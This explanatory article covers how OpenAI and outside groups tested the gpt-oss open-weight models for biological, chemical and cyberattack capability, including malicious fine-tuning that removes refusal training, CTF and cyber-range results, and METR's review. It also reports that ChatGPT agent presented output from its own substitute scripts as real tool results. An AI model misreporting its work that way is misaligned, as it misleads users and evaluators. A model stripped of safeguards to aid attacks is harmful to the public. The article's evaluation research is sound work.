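# Independent tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on biology, chemistry and cyberattack tasks

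## The gpt-oss models, the High threshold and the kinds of outside testing

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two large language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Both are open-weight models: anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them on their own machines and alter them. Before the release OpenAI tested whether the larger model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or mount serious cyberattacks. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b stays below the level of danger the company calls High, even after a skilled attacker has retrained it for harm. Critics dispute this below-threshold claim from opposite sides. Some think OpenAI's tests cannot rule High capability out, while others think the models are weaker than their published scores suggest.

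### The two models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller. Each layer contains small sub-networks called experts, 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, and a router selects four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The models therefore use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token, respectively, so they need little computation for their size.

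OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to about four bits each. As a result, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes, including many laptops. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially, and OpenAI adds its own usage policy.

Both models handle only text, so a user cannot show them a photograph of a failed experiment. OpenAI counts this as a limit on their usefulness in a laboratory. The models can search the web and run Python code if the user connects them to those tools.

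A user can set the models to low, medium or high reasoning effort with a line in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. At higher effort, the models write a longer chain of thought before answering, which can raise their scores considerably. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without tools, scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Results from an outside test run at low effort, or at an unreported setting, may therefore not be comparable with OpenAI's.

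OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data, and later trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The stock model, meaning gpt-oss exactly as released, still has that refusal training, but anyone who downloads it can remove the training. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts, patch weaknesses or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this for copies of the weights that other people hold. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on data they choose) to get past refusals or make them better at causing harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

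A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model can still release the model behind safeguards. An open-weight release leaves most such safeguards to whoever runs the model, so the decision to publish depends almost entirely on safety tests finding that the model lacks the capability.

### What "High" means

The High threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. The April 2025 version, which was in force when gpt-oss came out, covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes. The next level, Critical, is for models that could open unprecedented routes to such harm.

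For biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the term excludes complete laymen and practising virologists. "Known" excludes new pathogens, which fall under Critical. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the same person could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model can therefore be High even if other chatbots already offer the same help. OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful" or say how many novices would have to succeed.

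OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as the indicator for both kinds of risk. Its claim that the models fall below the High threshold covers chemical weapons, but almost all the evidence comes from biology.

The cyber definition has no novice in it and turns on automation. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations, start to finish, against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Either would be enough. (OpenAI also tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research, which plays no part in the dispute over gpt-oss.)

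OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance, but no single score determines whether a model is High. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs the test results with whatever other evidence it has. It can call for deeper study, such as probing by experts or laboratory trials, before it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

OpenAI had applied the High threshold twice in the months before gpt-oss, and both decisions were close. In April 2025 it judged its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be below High in every category, though it wrote in their system card that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in that product's system card that it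 had no definitive evidence of the model crossing the threshold, but was acting as a precaution because a series of small improvements can add up to a crossing.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks where it helps to search and combine many sources. On ten such questions, chosen partly because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI uses o3 as a main comparison for gpt-oss, so its claim that gpt-oss falls below the High threshold depends on where OpenAI judged that threshold to be.

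In August 2026 OpenAI was treating its new ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in both biology and cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, announced the company's first model to reach Critical in cyber. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the April 2025 wording is still the right one for interpreting the claim about gpt-oss.

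### How the tests work

Nobody can test the biological definition directly, since that would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they produce a weapon. Testers instead use proxy benchmarks, which are harmless tests of skills that a harmful project would also need. In one of OpenAI's, based on a public dataset called ProtocolQA, the model reads a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, is told what went wrong in the lab, and has to say how to fix it. A model that cannot do this would probably be a poor guide to a dangerous procedure. A good score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because answering written questions does not show that a beginner using the model could do the physical work.

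Some benchmarks are static, meaning the model just answers questions. In an agentic test, the model has tools and must take a series of actions, each depending on the last. Agentic tests can expose failures that don't show up when a model only answers questions. For example, when SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with specialist design software, the agent could not install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts instead, then presented their output as the real tool's results.

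Most cyber tests are agentic. The most common is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string of text, called the flag. It may have to break into a vulnerable web server, take apart a program to find its flaw, or defeat weak encryption. OpenAI uses more than 100 public CTFs, sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional skill levels, and gives the model a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But a CTF is a puzzle designed to have a solution, and it usually involves only one or two machines.

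A cyber range matches the wording of the High definition more closely. It is a simulated network in which the model must plan an attack and carry out several steps in sequence without being told where the weak points are. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which imitates a small online retailer, the model starts with access to one machine and must get through other systems to reach simulated sensitive customer data in cloud storage. OpenAI runs each scenario three ways: with only the goal and a login, with a rough plan added, and with part of the solution code supplied. A model that succeeds only when given part of the code has shown that it can finish an attack someone else designed.

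Refusal is one of two things that can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that declines to answer scores zero, just like a model that does not know the answer. On OpenAI's long-form questions about creating biological threats, the release versions of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused every item on operational planning, while "helpful-only" versions of the same models, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, scored above 20% in every category. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a zero caused by refusal gives little information about the risk.

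The other is weak elicitation. Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's best performance: the prompts, the tools, the reasoning effort, the software that lets the model act, and any extra training. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world, and its framework calls for fine-tuning as part of the tests when a company plans to release weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning (MFT). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced MFT as an attempt to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The OpenAI team trained the model to stop refusing requests and to improve at the dangerous skills.

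Scores can also be too high because a model with a web browser may find the answers to a public benchmark online, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI blocks certain sites and checks the records of test runs to limit this.

The number of attempts matters as much as any of this. Language models give different outputs on different runs, so testers repeat each task and often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the standard estimate is:

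pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs with no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one.

If a model solves a task in 2 of 16 runs, its estimated chance of success in a single attempt is 12.5%. There are 1,820 ways to pick twelve of the sixteen runs, and 91 of them, or 5%, include neither success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in twelve attempts (pass@12) is 95%. The same sixteen runs can therefore be reported as 12.5% or 95%. With only one success, the figures would be 6.25% and 75%, so a single lucky run can change a task's pass@12 by 20 points or more.

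OpenAI runs each CTF challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, but does not give the formula it uses. The earlier o3 system card said the figure was taken "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run). If that means the best 12 of the 16, a single success would count the challenge as fully solved, and OpenAI's scores would be higher than the standard estimate.

The right k depends on whether the attacker can quickly tell which attempt worked. A hacker can often try a dozen times and see at once which attempt succeeded, so pass@12 is a fair measure for many cyber tasks. A novice with twelve different answers to a laboratory question has no quick way to tell which one is correct, so pass@1 seems to be a better measure in that case.

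### Three kinds of outside testing

People outside OpenAI have examined gpt-oss in three quite different ways, and it is easy to credit one with the authority of another.

In a methodology review, outsiders read the developer's methods and results and recommend changes, without running the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for gpt-oss-120b before release. METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow, with OpenAI considering only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also reviewed the methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked for review instead of a repeat of the work because large-scale malicious fine-tuning needs infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. That explanation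 is reasonable, but the reviewers did not reproduce the central experiment.

In commissioned pre-release testing, the developer gives an outside group early access and the group runs its own tests. SecureBio did this for gpt-oss-120b in biology, and its work included a maliciously fine-tuned version that OpenAI has never released. OpenAI has these assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It also offers them payment, which never depends on the results, though some decline it.

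Uncommissioned post-release testing needs no permission because the weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested gpt-oss this way, though it works with OpenAI on other safety projects. Besides its review, METR also ran its own capability evaluations on gpt-oss-120b (METR, 2025). Testers who download the public weights can publish what they like, but they start from the stock model and have to fine-tune it themselves to find out what a hostile expert could make it do.

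## OpenAI's case that gpt-oss stays below the threshold

Testing the stock model alone could not justify the release, because anyone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss could retrain it first. OpenAI's argument therefore has several steps. In its strongest form it runs:

1. As released, gpt-oss-120b scores below the indicative thresholds for High capability.
2. An expert, well-funded attacker who retrains it for harm does not get it to High either.
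3. In biology, where the model is strongest, other open-weight models already come close to it.
4. Publishing the weights therefore adds little to the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's case rests mainly on its claim about retraining. If an expert using OpenAI's own training tools cannot get the model to High, people with fewer resources presumably can't either. Even if the tests understate what gpt-oss can do, OpenAI can still argue that someone who wants that help could already download a similar open-weight model. Whether this is the right comparison is a separate dispute. The comparison covers only biology, since for cyber Wallace and colleagues compare gpt-oss only with o3.

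High capability has no numerical cut-off, so OpenAI compares its fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with the scores of human experts on the same tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that is weaker than o3 should be below High as well. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results from Wallace and colleagues, who did not try to settle the risk level themselves, and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI does not report maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, so the conclusion for that model rests on its being less capable than gpt-oss-120b.

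### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assume that this attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. However, the assumed budget is in the same range as the cost of the gpt-oss-120b training run. OpenAI puts that run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, a type of data-centre processor, which comes to about $4.2 million at two dollars an hour, not counting any earlier experiments.

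This attacker is far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High capability. A novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of the training data, and Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to treat their results as an upper bound on how much the models could help novices. The reason is only partial, because a novice could download a version that someone more skilled had retrained and published.

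Malicious fine-tuning relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively this way. It continued the training with the tools it uses for its own reasoning models, and expected gains in particular skills but no dramatic change in general ability.

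The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was near 0%. With some tuning of the training settings, this did not lower the model's scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, the team then trained the model to browse the web as it reasoned. OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raises biology scores. The training questions came from public biology and chemistry datasets, OpenAI's in-house collections, and a new set aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team made the new set by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet for gpt-oss to learn to identify. Although the training covered some chemistry, OpenAI reports no separate chemistry test of the resulting model.

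For cyber, the team trained a different copy of the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges that were rated high-school or collegiate level or had no assigned level. The model had a web browser and the usual hacking tools. The team used Cybench, a public collection of CTF challenges, to decide when to stop training, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. It blocked websites with solutions and any page that contained the flag, and saw no cases of the model cheating through its browser.

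OpenAI ran all training and testing at the highest reasoning effort. This and the anti-refusal training remove two common reasons for a model to underperform.

### The biology results

OpenAI reports five biology tests in the model card. Four of them also appear in the main chart of the malicious fine-tuning paper, which shows the model's scores at each stage of training. The table gives those scores in per cent, alongside the best score from the three other open-weight models that OpenAI tested (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies).

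| Test | Human expert baseline | Stock gpt-oss-120b | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology data added | Best other open-weight model | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54 (median expert 42) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 (strong individual expert 63) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 |
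| Long-form questions | about 20 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 |

Only the long-form questions in the table directly cover making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous pathogens in national security. Another language model marks the answers against a detailed rubric. The stock model scored zero because it refused every question. After the team removed the refusals, it scored about three times the expert baseline, a baseline OpenAI describes as approximate. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 did equally well or better, within the margin of error.

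The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things people usually learn by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. Every model, including stock gpt-oss, scores between OpenAI's two human baselines. They all beat the 63% scored by an individual expert at the 80th percentile, but none reaches the 80% scored by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

The virology test is missing from the table because the paper and the card use different versions of it. In the card, OpenAI reports results on 350 unpublished SecureBio questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Every model scored above the human average of 40%, and o3 scored highest. Wallace and colleagues use SecureBio's updated version, on which the average expert scores 22%, and keep only the 101 questions that can be answered without an image.

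The remaining two tests measure protocol debugging. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions about published procedures, and 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. OpenAI built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, partly because reviewers wanted a similar test whose answers were not online. PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, then described a mistake and the failed result. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols, and 12 other PhD scientists answered one question on each. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile score of that group, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold.

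The fine-tuned model falls short of the expert baseline on both tests, and OpenAI's biology conclusion depends mainly on this. In the card, OpenAI says the model does not meet the indicative thresholds for complex protocol debugging and cannot take in images. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of the four biology tests.

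ProtocolQA is much stronger evidence than TroubleshootingBench that gpt-oss lacks the skill, because the fine-tuned model misses the threshold by a wider margin. On ProtocolQA, it scores about 26 points below the 54% baseline, or about 28 questions out of 108, and 14 points below the median expert. On TroubleshootingBench, it falls 10.7 points short of the threshold, which is between five and six questions out of 52, and o3 falls short by about two questions.

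OpenAI has described the 54% baseline in two ways. The OpenAI model card describes it as a "consensus" score, which pools the experts' answers, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned model scores well below 54%, so the discrepancy does not affect this result. It would matter for a model scoring in the forties, which would be better than the median PhD scientist but still below the baseline.

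From the stock model to the final version, malicious fine-tuning added only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA and 2.7 on TroubleshootingBench, even though the team had built training data for the skill these tests measure. On tacit knowledge nearly all the improvement came with browsing, and on long-form questions most of it came from removing refusals, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. These results could mean that the model is close to its ceiling and an attacker would hit the same limit, which would support OpenAI's case, or that the training data was not good enough. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

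Wallace and colleagues also tried asking each question on the tacit-knowledge test many times and taking the most common reply, as a user who cannot check the answers might do. This did not improve the score.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI had held gpt-oss back by limiting its biology training data. During the original training, OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well on biology, so an attacker may not gain much by restoring the missing half. But OpenAI had also removed documents it considered hazardous, and the researchers accept that training gpt-oss on those could bring gains beyond those from their own fine-tuning.

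### SecureBio's tests before release

SecureBio's work is the only part of the biology evidence in which an outside group tested the maliciously fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues report four automated tests run in partnership with it:

- a test of the knowledge needed to work with a particular set of pathogens
- a 200-question test on basic methods in molecular biology
- the 101 virology questions without images
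- 70 open-ended questions on expertise that only a small number of specialists have

On average across these tests, Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The model card's summary is more reassuring. OpenAI writes that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally above DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The card does not mention the tie with o3 on written questions. Both accounts can be true, because the card covers a broader set of work, including longer biological design tasks, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and manual red-teaming, where experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. A model could tie with o3 on written questions and still be less dependable over a long task.

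The tie matters because OpenAI uses o3 as a point of comparison. The paper's abstract says the fine-tuned model underperforms o3. That is true on OpenAI's own protocol tests, where the gaps are 11 and 6.5 points, but not on SecureBio's automated tests taken together. OpenAI's accounts of the tacit knowledge results are inconsistent. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by a point, but their chart has o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and the card also ranks o3 first. A gap that small is probably noise. When OpenAI released o3, it described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices, so being level with o3 in biology does not leave much room below the threshold.

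OpenAI notes that the software used to give DeepSeek a browser introduced some uncertainty into SecureBio's comparison, so the lead of 3 to 5 points is approximate. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include. The finding that these two models are competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's own follow-up tests.

### The cyber results

Malicious fine-tuning did very little to improve gpt-oss on cyberattack tasks. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model scored within 3 percentage points of o3, according to OpenAI. It scored slightly higher than the stock model, but Wallace and colleagues found that the difference was within the margin of error. On collegiate challenges, o3 came first and stock gpt-oss second. OpenAI left the fine-tuned model out of that comparison because it had trained the model on those challenges.

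In the card, OpenAI calls these results "comparable" to o3's, while the paper shows every version of gpt-oss scoring below o3. The two models are hard to tell apart, since the gap is 3 points and the margins of error are several points wide. This uncertainty matters less than it would in biology, because OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cyber. If that was right, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that equalled o3 would also be well below High.

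No model, including o3, solved any of OpenAI's five cyber range scenarios without help, although OpenAI ran each one 30 times. Four of the simulated networks were easy, and one, the online retailer, was of medium difficulty. Tasks on the easy ones included gaining higher access rights on a small network, and taking cloud credentials from a badly written web server and using them to reach another machine.

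Wallace and colleagues have no measured human score for these tests, but they expect that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs. They argue that a poor score strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks alone, though a good score would not prove High capability. The inference from a poor score is reasonable for the half of the cyber definition that concerns automating whole operations. However, the zeros do not show how close any model came to succeeding. They are also weaker evidence about the other half, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which the CTFs test more directly.

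OpenAI's two documents conflict on what happened when the models got hints in the form of a rough plan of attack. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some runs with hints succeeded. In the model card, OpenAI states that no model solved any scenario, with or without hints. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the release version for the card, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. This may explain the conflict, but OpenAI does not give an explanation.

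Fine-tuning helped less here than in biology, partly because browsing and removing refusals, which had worked best there, did little in the cyber tests. The stock model never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to use its browser in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures were not specific to cyber tasks. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made errors in calling its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed.

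The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by an earlier relative of o3, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

An attacker could also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need for a 75% success rate on the professional CTFs. They fitted this curve to their results:

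pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how much repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, and a hypothetical model with a 20% chance per attempt would have a more than 75% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. If α is 0.3, it would need about 440 attempts to reach 75%, because most retries repeat earlier mistakes.

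The estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts. The figure is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. OpenAI normally runs each challenge 16 times, so if the curve was fitted to those runs, the estimate extrapolates to more than twenty times the number of attempts observed. A small change in α would change the estimate a lot.

The protection from needing 367 attempts depends on the target. Someone attacking a live network would probably trigger alarms long before then, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers could keep trying after hundreds of failures. Wallace and colleagues say this may be feasible for well-resourced attackers. The High definition includes discovering vulnerabilities, and the need for many retries is a weaker safeguard against that than against attacks on live systems.

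### The comparison with other open-weight models

OpenAI's fallback argument is that gpt-oss adds little to what open-weight models could already do in biology. The test conditions strengthen this argument in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. It used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but it did not train them further or, in its own tests, give them a browser. Their worst-case scores would presumably be higher than those in the table.

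Perplexity Deep Research gives some idea of how much higher an open-weight model might score with better tools. Wallace and colleagues included it as a stand-in for such a model. The commercial research product, which appears to combine a DeepSeek model with web browsing, scored 75.5% on tacit knowledge, against 75.7% for fully fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim in the card's introduction than in the paper. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that on most tests an existing open model, as released, scores close to the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. In the paper, OpenAI's claim about most tests is about the *released* gpt-oss without browsing. The table supports the stronger claim for tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, but fine-tuned gpt-oss leads the best rival by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and by 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench.

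Even before fine-tuning, gpt-oss scores higher than the other open-weight models on the two tests whose results keep it below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues found its lead on TroubleshootingBench to be statistically significant. Both leads are small in absolute terms, and better tools might let the other models catch up. Still, the claim that gpt-oss adds little is weakest for the skill that OpenAI treats as the remaining obstacle.

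Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

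### The limits OpenAI admits

OpenAI presents malicious fine-tuning as a way to estimate the worst case but does not claim to have found the maximum. In the card, OpenAI calls its CTF scores probable lower bounds. The results are best read as what a strong team achieved in one serious attempt.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The cyber set had many cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. The models worked with a basic browser or terminal. Other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and assigns parts of a task to separate copies of a model. Such software could help with some of the failures on the cyber ranges, such as stopping too early.

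Test scores also leave out things that affect how useful a model is to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy it is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre processor, so it may attract people who could not run a bigger model with the same scores. But without a browser it gave wrong answers to 78% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, and a novice would have trouble telling which of its answers to trust.

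## The view that the tests do not rule out High capability

People who hold this view say that OpenAI's tests leave open whether gpt-oss-120b has High capability in biology, not that the model has it. After the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would, in retrospect, fit the description of High, and called this plausible but unlikely. He put the chance for o3 at 35%.

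The figure for o3 matters because OpenAI uses o3 as its yardstick. If there is a one-in-three chance that o3 was already High, then scoring a little below o3 is much weaker evidence that a model is below High. Greenblatt also thinks the gap between gpt-oss-120b and o3 is small. Assuming gpt-oss-120b could only be High if o3 was too, his estimates imply a 71% chance (25 divided by 35) that gpt-oss-120b was High if o3 was. Most of his uncertainty is about where the threshold lies rather than how the two models compare.

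### Greenblatt's reasons

Two months before gpt-oss came out, Greenblatt wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025) that o3 and some rival models outperform expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered the best public test. He knew of no publicly transparent test that ruled out substantial help with weapons, though he added that his understanding of the field was limited.

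He judged gpt-oss-120b to be nearly as capable as o3 and o4-mini, so the same doubt applied to it. He was fairly happy with OpenAI's evaluations and how it presented the scores. He thought the elicitation was reasonable for a low or moderate effort, meaning OpenAI had not done much research into how to draw biological skill out of a model. But he objected to the conclusion, because he thought the tests gave good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was not much better than other open-weight models and much weaker evidence that models of this strength are safe.

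Greenblatt also doubted that OpenAI's filtering of the training data had worked. OpenAI had reused its filters for hazardous material from an older model, GPT-4o. If the filters had removed much useful knowledge, gpt-oss-120b should have done clearly worse in biology than its general ability would predict, especially in virology. Greenblatt saw no such drop and guessed that the filtering did very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a large effect.

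Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b matches o4-mini in biology, which gives him some support, but the finding concerns the halving of certain datasets. They do not say whether o4-mini went through the same hazard filters, so the comparison can't show what effect those filters had. Either answer would be awkward for OpenAI. If the filters had little effect, the model still has most of the knowledge OpenAI wanted to keep out, but if they had a large effect, an attacker could gain a lot by restoring the missing material.

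Greenblatt was working from published scores. When a commenter objected that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss for benchmarks and that it did worse on private tests, he agreed that this was plausible and that the model could be much less capable than it looked. The 25% figure is too high if the model is much less capable than those scores suggest.

### The expected deaths

Greenblatt expected the release to kill about 2,000 people through bioterrorism, averaged over possible outcomes. In most of them nobody dies, and in a few a pandemic kills millions.

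Greenblatt did not show how he reached 2,000, but his earlier post gives a similar calculation for open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. He estimated that releasing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by raising the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%". He put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so a 0.1% increase would account for 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or pandemics considerably worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

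A 25% chance of causing 100,000 deaths a year equals 25,000 expected deaths a year, far more than Greenblatt's figure for gpt-oss. The difference is presumably because a terrorist could use other open-weight models instead, since Greenblatt said his figure would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models.

He still tentatively supported the release. He thinks the largest danger from AI is that far more powerful systems will take control from humans, and he put the chance of that at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, and he expected Redwood's research to gain from gpt-oss. One commenter on the earlier post replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and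 mostly worked with small ones. If that is right, much of the benefit could have come from releasing gpt-oss-20b alone.

He supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it strongly because of the deaths it could cause. In the earlier post he had written that releasing a model with a reasonable chance of being above the threshold would be a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial third party made the decision. He also wanted companies that release such models to filter out virology data and to campaign publicly for better screening of DNA orders.

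### METR's review

METR published its review of OpenAI's fine-tuning method in October 2025. For the review, METR did not test gpt-oss-120b or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Before making its recommendations, METR saw evidence about o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper with results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, transcripts of that model's test runs, and a detailed description of the training data. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments afterwards, and METR used the published paper to check what had changed.

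Besides setting the limit of 14 working days, OpenAI required recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and rely on data OpenAI could obtain. It also fixed the assumed attacker, which put some risks out of scope. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which others then build on. This could raise the model's dangerous skills without anyone intending harm.

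METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its report to OpenAI for approval. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It deleted a description of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The deleted passage covered OpenAI's response to a request for clear criteria for High capability, the point on which METR remained least satisfied. Readers therefore cannot find out what OpenAI changed on that point.

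METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did is as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. In response to them, OpenAI checked ProtocolQA for errors, added training data on debugging protocols, plotted how scores change with more computation per question, specified the attacker's resources, and separated refusals from genuine failures. The sixth was to set clear criteria for High capability and justify them, which METR considers only partly addressed.

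OpenAI adopted two of the six recommendations for additional tests. METR does not list the other four, but they were presumably feasible, since the guidelines excluded anything that would take more than 14 working days. Someone who doubts that the existing tests can rule out High capability would find this the least reassuring row in the table.

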